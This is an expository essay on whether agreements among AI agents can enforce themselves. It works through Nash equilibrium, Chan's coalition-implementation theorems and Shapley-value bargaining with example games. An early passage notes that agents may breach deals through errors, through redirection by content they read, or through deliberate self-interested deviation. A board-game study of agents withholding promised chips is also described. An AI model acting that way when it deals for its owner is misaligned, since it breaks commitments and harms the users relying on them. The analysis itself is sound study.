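# Can coalition agreements among AI agents enforce themselves? Nash implementation, trembling-hand perfection and execution errors

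## What it means for an agreement to enforce itself

An agreement is self-enforcing if keeping it is each party's best choice, even though no court, platform or other outside body would make them keep it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists have mostly applied it to people, firms and states. It is now also relevant to AI agents, programs that act for a user with little supervision, because they have begun to make deals with one another.

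Suppose three companies in three countries each run an AI agent that buys parts. The agents agree to pool what they know about suppliers. Each will clean up its records of prices and faults and send them to the other two by Friday. Cleaning the records takes paid computing time, and a competitor could make some use of them. The sums are too small for a lawsuit, the agents met on the open internet rather than on a marketplace with rules, and nobody holds a deposit. On Friday each agent can send the records, send nothing, or send rubbish.

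Parts of this story have already happened. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 employees and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking for approval. Colleagues then met and swapped the goods, as the company had promised they would, so the experiment tested bargaining but relied on the employer and its staff to keep the bargains. Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a setting closer to that of the three buyers, which it does not count as a society: independent agents on the open internet, each serving its own user, with no shared protocol, norms or way to settle disputes.

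*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) lists three reasons an agent may not do what it agreed to do. It may make mistakes, something it reads may redirect it, or it may pursue its own interests. A mistake is an execution error, an actual failure to do what the agent agreed to do. A breach that the agent intended before it acted is a planned deviation. Redirection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because somebody planned the breach, but not necessarily the agent. Self-enforcement mainly addresses planned deviations, by removing the motive for them. Whether it also helps against execution errors is a separate question.

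### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In a game, each player (here, each agent) has a set of strategies. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines a strategy as a complete plan that specifies a move for every occasion on which the player may have to make one. If all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is a single move, such as "send the records". Every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player, as the player judges it.

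When an agent has an owner, its payoff is mostly the owner's. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who gives an agent their banking details but does not want it to donate the balance to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. On this view, agents should cooperate only when both sides gain. But a payoff has to include everything that motivates the agent. If training has given an agent a strong aversion to breaking promises, that aversion is part of its payoff, and the agent is playing a different game from one that lacks it.

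A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do, and strictly dominant if every alternative is worse in every case. Few games are simple enough for every player to have a dominant strategy. Nash equilibrium is a weaker concept. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose players agree on what each will do, then choose separately. If the agreed strategies are a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by breaking its word while the others keep theirs. Otherwise, at least one player does, and the others can foresee this. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, notes that people sometimes call a Nash equilibrium a "self-enforcing agreement" because players who can talk beforehand may be able to select one by negotiation. Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, treats it as well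 known that Nash equilibrium identifies what a non-binding agreement can achieve in static games, where nobody sees the others' moves before choosing. For games that unfold over time, theorists usually use subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, but Catonini questions whether this captures self-enforcement.

### Two running games

Much of what follows uses two small games. In each, two agents have made an agreement, and each agent then chooses separately whether to keep or break it. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

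| Game A | Partner keeps | Partner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| **Break** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

| Game B | Partner keeps | Partner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Break** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Game A is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits two of the parts buyers. If both send their records, each gains 2. If only one sends them, the other gets 3 because it receives records and saves the cost of cleaning its own. The sender gets −4 because it has paid that cost and helped a competitor. So if its partner keeps the agreement, an agent gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If its partner breaks the agreement, the agent gets 0 by breaking it and −4 by keeping it. Breaking is strictly dominant, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to break, although both would be better off if both kept the agreement. Trust does not help, because an agent that is certain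 its partner will keep the agreement still does better by breaking it.

Game B is an assurance game, in which each side does better by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it too. Suppose two agents agree to prepare a bid for a large contract, each writing half. Either could drop the bid and take small jobs instead. A complete bid brings each agent 9, and half a bid brings nothing. Small jobs bring each agent 7 if both pursue them, or 8 to an agent that has them to itself. If its partner keeps the agreement, an agent gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. If its partner breaks the agreement, an agent gets 0 by keeping it and 7 by breaking it. "Both keep" and "both break" are therefore equilibria.

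What an agent should do in game B therefore depends on what it expects its partner to do. If it thinks its partner will keep the agreement with probability p, its expected payoff is 9p from keeping and 8p + 7(1 − p) from breaking. Keeping is better only when p is above 7/8. An agent needs that much confidence even though both agents like the outcome of keeping best, so the label "self-enforcing" is open to dispute even here. The game comes, by way of Maskin, from the economist Robert Aumann, whose 1990 paper is titled *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*.

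### What an outside enforcer adds

External enforcement comes from any court, platform or piece of code outside the members' control that makes breaking an agreement impossible or penalizes it. Suppose an enforcer in game A fines an agent f whenever it breaks the agreement. Against a partner that keeps the agreement, breaking now yields 3 − f, which is less than the 2 from keeping when f exceeds 1. Against a partner that breaks it, breaking yields −f, which is less than the −4 from keeping only when f exceeds 4. A fine between 1 and 4 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with two equilibria, and a fine above 4 makes keeping strictly dominant. The same calculation applies to the agent that is averse to breaking promises, except that its "fine" is internal and needs no enforcer.

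Wyse and colleagues built both situations into a board game for language models. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player holds red chips and the other blue, so on many boards they need each other's chips. In one version, a player can promise to cover some of its partner's later steps. It may later withhold a chip on purpose, which is a planned deviation, or have none left, which is an execution error. Each leftover chip is worth 5 points to a player that reaches the goal, so withholding can raise its score. In another version, the players first negotiate a contract, and software enforces it externally by making the promised transfers automatically. A player that cannot cover a transfer scores zero. Wyse and colleagues think agents especially need external enforcement, because an owner can start and stop them at will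 and they may never acquire the lasting reputation that makes an unenforced promise credible.

Textbooks often use enforcement to divide game theory in two. Cooperative theory studies coalitions whose agreements bind, and non-cooperative theory studies individual players who can rely only on each other's interests. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, writes that contract law can back cooperative agreements, while non-cooperative ones have to rest on credible threats by individuals. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, objects to the textbook division. He argues that cooperative theory recommends payoffs but doesn't cover how to impose them, and that non-cooperative theory needs an enforcer too, because somebody has to carry out the sentence when both prisoners in the dilemma confess. He quotes Nash, who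 wrote in 1953 that "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments".

Serrano is right that something must always connect moves to payoffs. The file transfer has to work and the money has to arrive. But such machinery can run the same way whether or not anybody has agreed to anything, and then an agreement holds only if keeping it is in the members' own interests. An agreement no longer enforces itself when the payoffs depend on the agreement itself, as when a member who breaks it loses a deposit, or when software moves a chip because a contract provides for it.

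### Coalitions, worth and value

A coalition is a group of agents that agree to act jointly. Formally, any non-empty set of players counts, even a single player. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can obtain. This total makes sense only if members can transfer payoff to one another one for one, as they can with money. In game A, each agent alone is worth 0. The pair is worth 4, because the total payoff is 4 if both keep the agreement, −1 if only one breaks it and 0 if both break it.

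The worth of a coalition S can depend on how the outsiders group themselves. If two of the three parts buyers merge their orders, suppliers may be less willing to bargain with the third. Game theorists call this an externality and write the worth as v(S, π), where the partition π is the division of all the players into coalitions. A list of worths is called a partition function if it allows for externalities and a characteristic function if it does not.

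Here, a value is a rule for dividing worth among members. (Chan and others also use the word for the worth itself.) The best known is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds to the total when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In game A, the first agent to join adds 0 and the second adds 4, so each averages 2. If agent 1 could earn 1 by itself, it would add 1 when it joined first and 4 when it joined second, so it would get 2.5 and agent 2 would get 1.5.

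Dividing a coalition's worth well does not ensure that its members will produce it. When both agents in game A keep their agreement, each receives exactly its Shapley value, yet each could still gain 1 by breaking the agreement. Wanting to be in the coalition does not ensure that they will keep it either. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls a grouping of language-model agents "Nash-stable" if no agent would rather belong to a different coalition or be on its own. The pair in game A passes this test if we credit it with its agreed payoffs, since each agent gets 2 with its partner and 0 alone. But an agent can break the agreement without leaving the coalition, by taking its partner's records and sending none.

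### Three things called implementation

Much of the confusion about self-enforcing coalitions comes from the word "implement", which has three uses in this literature.

Chan uses "implementation" to mean deriving worth from equilibrium play. He starts from a list of coalition worths and looks for an ordinary game that could have generated it. To test a candidate game, he divides the players into coalitions in every possible way, treats each coalition as one player, and solves the resulting "composite" game. The candidate implements the list if every coalition's payoff in the solution equals its worth on the list.

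In the Nash program, which Nash began in 1953, theorists take each coalition's worth as given and design bargaining rules for dividing it. The rules specify who makes an offer, who may refuse, and what happens after a refusal. They implement a value if self-interested players who follow them end up, in equilibrium, with the division that the value prescribes. In a later survey, Serrano reports that theorists have found such rules for most of the main ways of dividing worth, including the Shapley value.

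In mechanism design, a game implements a social goal if its designer has chosen the rules so that equilibrium play attains the goal. One such goal is selling a good to the buyer who values it most. Maskin uses "implement" in this sense.

### The argument to be tested

With these terms in hand, one can state a tempting argument about coalitions of AI agents.

1. The worth of coalitions can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.
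2. The worth of coalitions can also be implemented in trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium that has to withstand some pattern of ever rarer mistakes.
3. Therefore coalition agreements hold without outside enforcement, and they survive execution errors.

Chan proved both premises for wide classes of superadditive games, in which merging two coalitions never lowers their total (weak) or always raises it (strict). Premise 1 holds for every strictly superadditive partition function and every weakly superadditive characteristic function. Premise 2 holds for every weakly superadditive partition function. Chan regards weak superadditivity as the least we should expect when forming a coalition does not itself reduce payoffs, since a merged coalition can keep doing what its parts did before.

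He does not draw this conclusion, and he says at the outset that his coalitions consist of players who have signed binding agreements. Readers might draw it from the vocabulary, because people call Nash equilibria self-enforcing and a trembling hand sounds like an agent that makes errors. Premise 1 implies that agreements hold only if the equilibrium that yields the coalition's worth is an equilibrium among the agents who could break the agreement. To conclude from premise 2 that agreements also survive errors, one must assume that real agents' errors are similar enough to the theory's trembles, whose probability shrinks to zero.

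Game A casts doubt on the inference from premise 1, because it is one of Chan's own implementations. In his recipe for two players, each gets a/2 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets θ + 1 and its partner gets −2θ. Here a is the worth of the pair and θ is any sufficiently large number the theorist chooses. Setting a = 4 and θ = 2 produces game A, which implements a worth of 4 for the pair in Nash equilibrium. But when the two agents choose separately, each breaks the agreement.

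## Deriving a coalition's worth from equilibrium play

A list of coalition worths does not include how the members earn them. In game A, for instance, the pair has a worth of 4, but the list does not specify which moves produce it. Game theorists have usually started with an ordinary game and computed what each coalition could obtain by playing it jointly. This is hard because what two agents can earn together often depends on what a third does, so giving the pair a single worth requires an assumption about the third agent.

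### Guaranteed payoffs

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory in 1944, assumed the worst. In their account everybody else bands together against a coalition, and the coalition's worth is its maximin payoff, the highest total it can guarantee itself whatever its opponents do. As Chan recounts, Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg extended the idea in 1960 and laid the foundations for two versions of it. In the α version, the coalition chooses its joint strategy first and the outsiders then do their worst. In the β version, the outsiders commit themselves first and the coalition replies. Suppose two agents want to meet a third at one of two marketplaces, and the third wants to avoid them. If the pair has to choose first, it can guarantee nothing. If it chooses second, it can guarantee a meeting. (When both sides may toss coins, the gap closes, and either version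 gives the pair an even chance.)

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, pessimism of this kind is reasonable because outsiders who pursue their own interests also do the coalition as much harm as they can. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern spent more than 400 of their 740 pages on zero-sum games, and suspects that by the time they reached other games they were too fond of the device to abandon it. They acknowledged that a coalition's desire to harm its opponent "is by no means obvious" in general, but defended their method on the ground that threats can extract compensation. They admitted that this was no real justification and relied instead on the method's success in examples.

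Ray's example is a market with two firms. Each decides how much to sell, and the price falls as their total sales rise. Let the profit on each unit be 12 minus the total number of units sold. In equilibrium each firm sells 4 units and earns 16. If they merged, they could sell 6 units in total and earn 36. A single firm is worth 16, because that is what it should expect if it walks away from merger talks. It can guarantee itself only 0, since its rival could sell 12 units and wipe out all profit, but the rival would then earn nothing either and so has no reason to do it.

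The error matters most when the members divide what they have earned. Suppose agent 2 in game A acquires a third move, sabotage, which gives agent 2 a payoff of −1 and agent 1 a payoff of −10, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 would never use it, since breaking the agreement always gives it a higher payoff, and the equilibrium still gives each agent 0. Yet agent 1's guaranteed payoff has dropped from 0 to −10. If we compute the Shapley value from guaranteed payoffs, agent 1's share of the pair's 4 falls from 2 to −3 and agent 2's rises from 2 to 7. Agent 1 would be giving up part of its payoff to avoid a move that would also hurt agent 2. Agent 2 might be able to make the threat credible, perhaps by building a reputation for carrying out threats, but as Ray says of von Neumann and Morgenstern's defence, that would be a different game, played over time.

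Guaranteed payoffs can also fail to reflect differences between players. Chan considers firms with unequal production costs. Any group smaller than the whole industry can guarantee itself only 0, so the Shapley value gives the lowest-cost and highest-cost firms equal shares of the monopoly profit.

### Letting outsiders pursue their own interests

In 1997 Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens offered an alternative, the γ version, which sets a coalition's worth equal to what it earns in a Nash equilibrium against outsiders who each act alone. *A substitute for the classical Neumann--Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) also distinguishes worth functions that come from optimisation, such as α and β, from those that come from equilibrium, such as γ. In the two-firm market a single firm's γ worth is 16, and in game A with sabotage added, agent 1's is still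 0. A player's equilibrium payoff is never below its guaranteed payoff, because a player getting less would switch to the strategy that guarantees more.

With three or more agents, though, the assumption that each outsider acts alone is itself a guess. The three parts buyers from earlier, for example, might have the following worths.

| How the buyers group themselves | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
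| All separate | 0 each |
| Two together, one alone | 4 for the pair, −1 for the buyer left out |
| All three together | 9 |

The −1 is the externality that two buyers impose on the third when they merge their orders. A single buyer's γ worth is 0, since the γ version assumes that the other two stay apart. If we assumed that outsiders always unite, it would be −1. Both values are valid, and a partition function keeps both because it has a separate entry for every embedded coalition (a coalition together with the partition it belongs to). The externality here is negative because the merger hurts the buyer outside it. In the market for a single good, mergers usually help the firms outside them, so the externality is positive.

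A partition function of this kind needs a theory of how coalitions play against one another, and several authors supplied one from the early 1980s onwards. Ray's version, coalitional equilibrium, takes a partition as fixed and treats each coalition as a player that can choose any combination of its members' moves. These choices are an equilibrium if no coalition could make all its members better off by changing its joint move, given what the other coalitions are doing. When every agent is on its own, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. When all agents are in one coalition, every outcome that they could not all improve on is an equilibrium. In between, agents cooperate within coalitions, and the coalitions compete with one another. Ray warns that coalitional equilibrium is not a refinement of Nash equilibrium in the underlying game, so a member may do better by departing from its coalition's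 equilibrium move.

### Composite games and implementability

Ray derives worths from games, whereas Chan derives games from worths. In his composite game for a partition π, each coalition in π is one player. Its strategies are all the combinations of its members' strategies, and its payoff is the sum of their payoffs. A game with n agents has one composite game for every partition of the agents, including the original game, in which every agent is a coalition of one. Three agents therefore give five composite games, and ten agents give 115,975.

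The original game implements the worth function v under a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, if the solution of every composite game gives each coalition S a payoff of v(S, π). A composite game may have several solutions, but they must all give the same payoffs, since otherwise a coalition would have no definite worth. Ray imposes a similar condition, which he calls essential uniqueness, on the games he studies.

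Game A passes. When its agents play separately, there is a single equilibrium, in which each gets 0. The pair, playing as one player, picks "both keep" and gets 4.

Under Nash equilibrium, game B implements no worth function. The pair would choose "both keep" and get 18. But the separate agents have two equilibria, one that gives each agent 9 and one that gives each 7, and the definition doesn't select between them. This is a little awkward, because game B is the only running example in which keeping the agreement is an equilibrium.

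### When a merger pays

Chan's theorems cover superadditive worth functions. Let S and T be two coalitions in the same partition π, and let π′ be the partition that results when they merge and nobody else moves. A worth function is weakly superadditive if

v(S, π) + v(T, π) ≤ v(S ∪ T, π′)

for all such pairs, and strictly superadditive if the left side is always smaller.

Chan's argument for the weak condition is that a merged coalition can keep doing what its parts did, but this leaves out how outsiders react. With three separate firms in the market described above, each sells 3 units and earns 9. If two of them merge, the merged firm and the outsider each sell 4 units and earn 16, so the two partners together earn 16 instead of 18. Ray's general formula for such markets gives the same comparison. If the merged firm were committed to selling 6 units, as its parts did, the outsider would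 keep selling 3 and the partners would still earn 18. Without that commitment, the merged firm's best response to an outsider that sells 3 is to sell only 4.5. The outsider can foresee this cut and expand, so the merger makes the partners worse off by changing what the outsider can expect of them.

Superadditivity is therefore a substantial assumption about worth that comes from equilibrium play. The three-firm market implements its own worth function, which is not superadditive, so the assumption is not necessary. Chan's argument does hold for the grand coalition of all the agents, because it has no outsiders to react. Ray notes that the grand coalition can always do whatever the separate coalitions in a partition can.

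### Building the game

Chan's proof is constructive: given a suitable list of worths, he writes down a game that implements it. The construction has three steps.

He first gives each agent one strategy for every coalition it could belong to, including itself alone. Buyer 1 has four: "alone", "with 2", "with 3" and "all three". In game A, "keep" is the strategy for the pair and "break" is the strategy for the single agent. With n agents, each has 2^(n−1) strategies, or 512 when n is 10.

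Chan's names are labels for actions, and a coalition either exists or doesn't before anybody acts. Agents don't form a coalition by naming it, as they do in some other theorists' games. *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 1* (Levando, 2016) presents a game in which each player names an entire partition, and a rule supplied from outside, which Chan's model lacks, turns conflicting choices into one outcome.

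Next he sorts the agents in every possible outcome into matched and unmatched. An agent is matched if every member of the coalition it has named has named that coalition too. An agent that chooses "alone" is therefore always matched. If buyer 1 chooses "with 2" and buyer 2 chooses "alone", buyer 2 is matched and buyer 1 is not. The number of matched agents is k. If everyone is matched (k = n), the named coalitions form a partition, and each partition corresponds to exactly one such outcome.

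Last come the payoffs. Each agent receives u = θf + g, where θ is a positive constant and f and g depend on the outcome:

- f is −n for an unmatched agent and n − k for a matched one.
- g is an equal share of the coalition's worth, v(S, π)/|S|, if everyone is matched. Otherwise it is |S|, the size of the agent's coalition, for a matched agent and 0 for an unmatched one.

When everyone is matched, f is 0 for all agents, so θ has no effect and each coalition's payoffs add up to its worth, which is how the list of worths enters the game. In every other outcome, f rewards the matched agents and punishes the unmatched ones, on a scale set by θ. A large θ ensures that each coalition does best by playing the strategies that bear its own name, whatever the outsiders do. The coalition's size, which is also part of g, matters when some outsider is unmatched and a coalition must choose whether to act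 as one unit or split into smaller matched groups. Two agents matched with each other get 2 each from g, while two agents who are each matched alone get only 1 each.

In Game A, two agents have a joint worth of a = 4, and θ = 2. The payoffs come from f and g as follows.

| Agent's move | Partner's move | f | g | 2f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Break | Keep | 1 | 1 | 3 |
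| Keep | Break | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Break | Break | 0 | 0 | 0 |

θ must satisfy two conditions. First, each agent must do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, whatever its partner does. If the partner keeps it, this requires θ + 1 > a/2, or θ > a/2 − 1. If the partner breaks it, this requires 0 > −2θ, which holds for any positive θ. Second, the pair's total must be highest when both keep the agreement. A lone breach yields a total of (θ + 1) − 2θ = 1 − θ, which is less than a only if θ > 1 − a. Chan's condition combines the two bounds as θ > max(a/2 − 1, 1 − a). For a = 4, the bound is max(1, −3) = 1, so θ = 2 satisfies the condition.

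The condition fails at θ = 1/2, where an agent that breaks the agreement alone gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by keeping it. "Both keep" then becomes an equilibrium alongside "both break", so the separate agents no longer have a definite worth, and the implementation fails for the same reason as game B. Chan's game works for two agents because θ is large enough to make breaking the agreement attractive.

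The same method works for the three buyers, and θ = 2 is again large enough. Everyone is matched in five of the 64 outcomes, and those five give the worths in the table above: 0 for each separate buyer, 2 each for a pair and −1 for the buyer it leaves out, and 3 each if all three cooperate. Now suppose buyers 1 and 2 form one coalition in the composite game. If buyer 3 chooses "alone", the pair earns 4 by playing "with each other", 0 if both play "alone", and a negative amount from any other combination. If buyer 3 chooses "all three", the pair could earn 6 by joining in, but it earns 8 by playing "with each other", because buyer 3 is then unmatched and f rewards the pair. If buyer 3 tries to match with just one of the two, the pair's best reply is again "with each other", which earns 8. So "with each other" is strictly dominant for the pair, and "alone" is strictly dominant for buyer 3.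 The composite game therefore has one equilibrium, in which the pair gets 4 and buyer 3 gets −1.

### Three theorems and a missing condition

Theorem 1 generalises the example by showing that every strictly superadditive partition function is implementable under Nash equilibrium. The proof shows that, for large θ, every coalition's own plan (the strategies named after it) is strictly dominant. It holds the outsiders' moves fixed and considers each way the coalition could deviate. If a deviation leaves any member unmatched, the coalition's total f falls, and a large θ makes this loss outweigh any gain in g. If all members stay matched but some match with outsiders, k rises and f again falls. If the coalition splits into smaller matched groups, f does not change, so the comparison depends on g. Splitting lowers the total worth, by superadditivity, if everyone in the game is matched, and otherwise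 lowers the total of the squared group sizes. Since the game has finitely many outcomes, some finite θ is large enough for all these comparisons. Each composite game then has a single equilibrium, in which all coalitions play their own plans and receive their worths.

The step about splitting needs more than Chan's definition. The definition compares two coalitions with their merger, but a coalition of three can split into three parts at once. Without externalities, comparing two coalitions at a time is enough, because the parts can merge in pairs and gain at each stage. With externalities, the first merger may harm the part that has not yet merged. Suppose separate agents get 0 each, a pair gets 1 and leaves the third agent with −5, and all three together get −1. Every merger of two coalitions then raises their combined worth: two separate agents go from 0 to 1, and a pair and the third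 agent go from −4 to −1. But no game can implement these worths, because the three agents together could always do what they did separately and get 0.

*Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) had already shown that a natural extension of superadditivity does not guarantee that the grand coalition is efficient when there are externalities. Theorem 1 holds if we require that any number of coalitions gain by merging simultaneously, which *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) calls a strong condition. Chan includes this requirement in his three-agent example, where the worth of all three together must exceed the sum of their separate worths, but not in his general definition. Adding it to the definition is easy, but the theorem then covers a somewhat smaller class of games than its wording suggests.

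Theorem 2 states that every weakly superadditive characteristic function is implementable under Nash equilibrium, so mergers that bring no gain are allowed if there are no externalities. A coalition that gains nothing by merging is indifferent between acting as one unit and acting as its separate parts, so the composite game can have several equilibria. These equilibria all give the same payoffs, because the coalition's total is the same either way by assumption and, in a characteristic function, the outsiders' worths do not depend on how others group themselves.

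Externalities would make a coalition's worth ambiguous. Suppose buyers 1 and 2 are indifferent between merging and staying separate, but buyer 3 gets 5 if they merge and 0 if they don't. Both choices are equilibria, so buyer 3's worth could be 5 or 0. Chan's Theorem 4 deals with such cases by switching to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which in his construction selects one of the tied equilibria.

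Theorem 3 returns to strictly superadditive partition functions and replaces Nash equilibrium with rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of strategies that are never a best reply to anything the other players might still do. This demands less than Nash equilibrium, because players must be rational, believe that the others are, and so on, but need not predict one another correctly. The theorem follows directly from the proof of Theorem 1, so it needs the same repair. When each coalition has a strictly dominant plan, which is best whatever the other coalitions do, the first round of deletion removes every other plan and leaves only one outcome.

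Such dominance is unusual, because in most markets or negotiations a coalition's best plan depends on what its rivals choose. Chan's revised version, *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games* (2025), replaces "implementable" with "represented". In it, he concedes that the structure is rare in economic situations and adds that other implementations need not have it. The theorems establish that at least one game yields each list of worths, but Chan takes no position on whether that game resembles the situation of any actual agents.

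### What holds the coalition together

Chan writes that the binding agreements inside his coalitions hold "under external enforcement rather than self-enforcement". This convention is old. Ray says that how an agreement binds is not up for discussion in the cooperative tradition, and Ray and Vohra (2013), in their survey *Coalition Formation*, presume that the enforcement problem is solved once a coalition has settled on its joint actions.

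A referee of Chan's 2025 article objected that assuming free and enforceable agreements excludes the commitment problems that lead people to connect cooperative with non-cooperative games. Chan answered that the assumption is common and that one can subtract any cost of enforcement from the coalition's worth. This works while the cost is smaller than the gain. If enforcing the agreement in game A cost 5, the pair's net worth would be −1, and no game could implement that, because the pair could always earn 0 without the agreement. Subtraction also doesn't help where no enforcer exists, as with the three buyers on the open internet.

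Enforcement enters the mathematics when one player replaces several. In game A, the pair acts as a single player and picks the outcome with the largest total. The pair could still choose the lone breach, but its total is only −1. The breach is worth 3 to the individual agent who commits it, but that agent is no longer a player and so can't choose it alone.

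## Dividing the worth through bargaining rules

In Chan's games, each member of a coalition receives an equal share of its worth. His theorems depend only on the coalition's total, so equal shares are just the easiest choice. An agent that brings in most of the gain would have reason to object. The Nash program deals with this dispute by looking for bargaining rules whose equilibrium gives the division that a cooperative value prescribes.

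Suppose three agents can work together on a job. None can earn anything alone. Agents 1 and 2 can earn 60 as a pair, agents 1 and 3 can earn 48, and agents 2 and 3 can earn 30. All three together can earn 96. There are no externalities.

### The Shapley value

An agent's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average of what that agent adds over all the orders in which the agents can join. Three agents can join in six orders.

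| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 36 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 66 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 66 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **31** | **25** |

In the order 2, 3, 1, for example, agent 2 adds nothing, agent 3 brings the total to 30, and agent 1 raises it from 30 to 96. With n players, the value of player i is

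φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which i joins right after the other members of S and before everybody else.

Shapley also derived the formula from four conditions and proved that no other rule meets them all. The players must share the whole worth of the grand coalition. Two players who contribute the same to every coalition must get the same amount. A player who never contributes anything must get nothing. If the players face two games at once, each player's share of the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two separate games.

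An arbitrator might find these conditions persuasive, but they don't explain why agent 1 would settle for 40. The other two can earn only 30 without agent 1, so it could hold out for 66. Nash approached this kind of problem by turning the steps of a negotiation into moves in a game and solving the game. He regarded this method and the use of axioms as complementary, writing that each "helps to justify and clarify the other" (quoted in Serrano).

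The rules could simply pay out the Shapley value if everyone agrees to it and impose a terrible outcome otherwise. Agreement would then be an equilibrium, but the same method works for any division, so, as Serrano says, it explains nothing about the Shapley value in particular. The interesting mechanisms are those whose rules don't refer to the Shapley value.

### Bidding for the right to propose

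In 2001, Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein, in *Bidding for the Surplus*, published a mechanism of this kind. It has three stages.

1. Each agent offers a payment, its bid, to each of the others. An agent's net bid is the sum of the bids it makes minus the sum of the bids the others make to it. The agent with the highest net bid becomes the proposer and pays its bids at once. A random draw settles ties.
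2. The proposer offers each of the others a further payment for joining the grand coalition.
3. The others reply in turn. If all accept, the proposer makes the payments and keeps what remains of the worth. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with its stand-alone worth, minus the bids it has already paid, and the rest start again without it.

We can solve the game backwards, starting from the case where agent 1 has already left and agents 2 and 3 are bargaining over 30. A responder who refuses ends up alone with 0, so the proposer can offer 0 and keep all 30. Since proposing is worth 30 and responding is worth 0, each agent bids 15 for the right to propose. The winner pays the loser 15 and keeps the other 15.

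If agent 1 is the proposer at the start, agents 2 and 3 know that each can get 15 by refusing. Agent 1 therefore has to offer each of them 15 and has no reason to offer more, which leaves it with 66 before subtracting its bids. If agent 2 proposes instead, it offers 24 each to agents 1 and 3, who could share 48 without it. If agent 3 proposes, it has to offer each of the others 30.

Proposing is attractive, and the bids offset its advantage. In equilibrium, agent i's bid to agent j equals j's Shapley value minus the offer i will make to j. Agent 2's Shapley value is 31 and agent 1 will offer it only 15, so agent 1 bids 16 to agent 2. Agent 3's Shapley value is 25 and agent 1 will offer it 15, so agent 1 bids 10 to agent 3.

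| Proposer | Bids it pays | Offer to each responder | What the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16 to agent 2, 10 to agent 3 | 15 | 96 − 26 − 30 = 40 |
| Agent 2 | 16 to agent 1, 1 to agent 3 | 24 | 96 − 17 − 48 = 31 |
| Agent 3 | 10 to agent 1, 1 to agent 2 | 30 | 96 − 11 − 60 = 25 |

Agents 1 and 2 bid 16 to each other, agents 1 and 3 bid 10, and agents 2 and 3 bid 1. All net bids are therefore zero, and the draw decides who proposes. The symmetry comes from a general property of the Shapley value: agent 1's presence raises agent 2's value by exactly as much as agent 2's presence raises agent 1's. (Here, agent 2 has 15 without agent 1 and 31 with it, while agent 1 has 24 without agent 2 and 40 with it.)

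The draw does not affect any agent's payoff. Agent 1, for example, gets 40 if it proposes, 16 + 24 = 40 if agent 2 does, and 10 + 30 = 40 if agent 3 does. Nor can it gain by changing its bids. If it bids more in total, it is sure to propose but keeps less than 40. If it bids less, another agent proposes and it still gets 40.

The result holds for every game in which a single player never lowers the total by joining a coalition. In these games, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives exactly the Shapley value. *Bidding for the surplus* also extends the mechanism to weighted versions of the value and to settings where the grand coalition is not the most productive arrangement.

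### Random proposers and buyouts

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simpler mechanism in 1996. It picks the proposer at random, without bids. If anyone refuses the offer, everyone stays with probability ρ and a new draw follows. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposer must leave with whatever it can earn alone.

When ρ is 0, the offers are the same as above, and the proposer keeps all of the rest. The division is then (66, 15, 15) if agent 1 proposes, (24, 48, 24) if agent 2 does, and (30, 30, 36) if agent 3 does. The average of the three divisions is (40, 31, 25), so agents get their Shapley values in expectation, but the actual division depends heavily on which agent is drawn to propose.

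The result, as Serrano reports it, covers all games in which larger coalitions are worth at least as much as smaller ones, and uses stationary subgame perfect equilibrium. "Stationary" means that an offer depends only on who is still in the game, and a reply depends only on what the offer gives the responder, so agents can't punish one another for earlier behaviour. Vijay Krishna and Serrano showed that the equilibrium remains unique without this restriction if ρ is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three agents.

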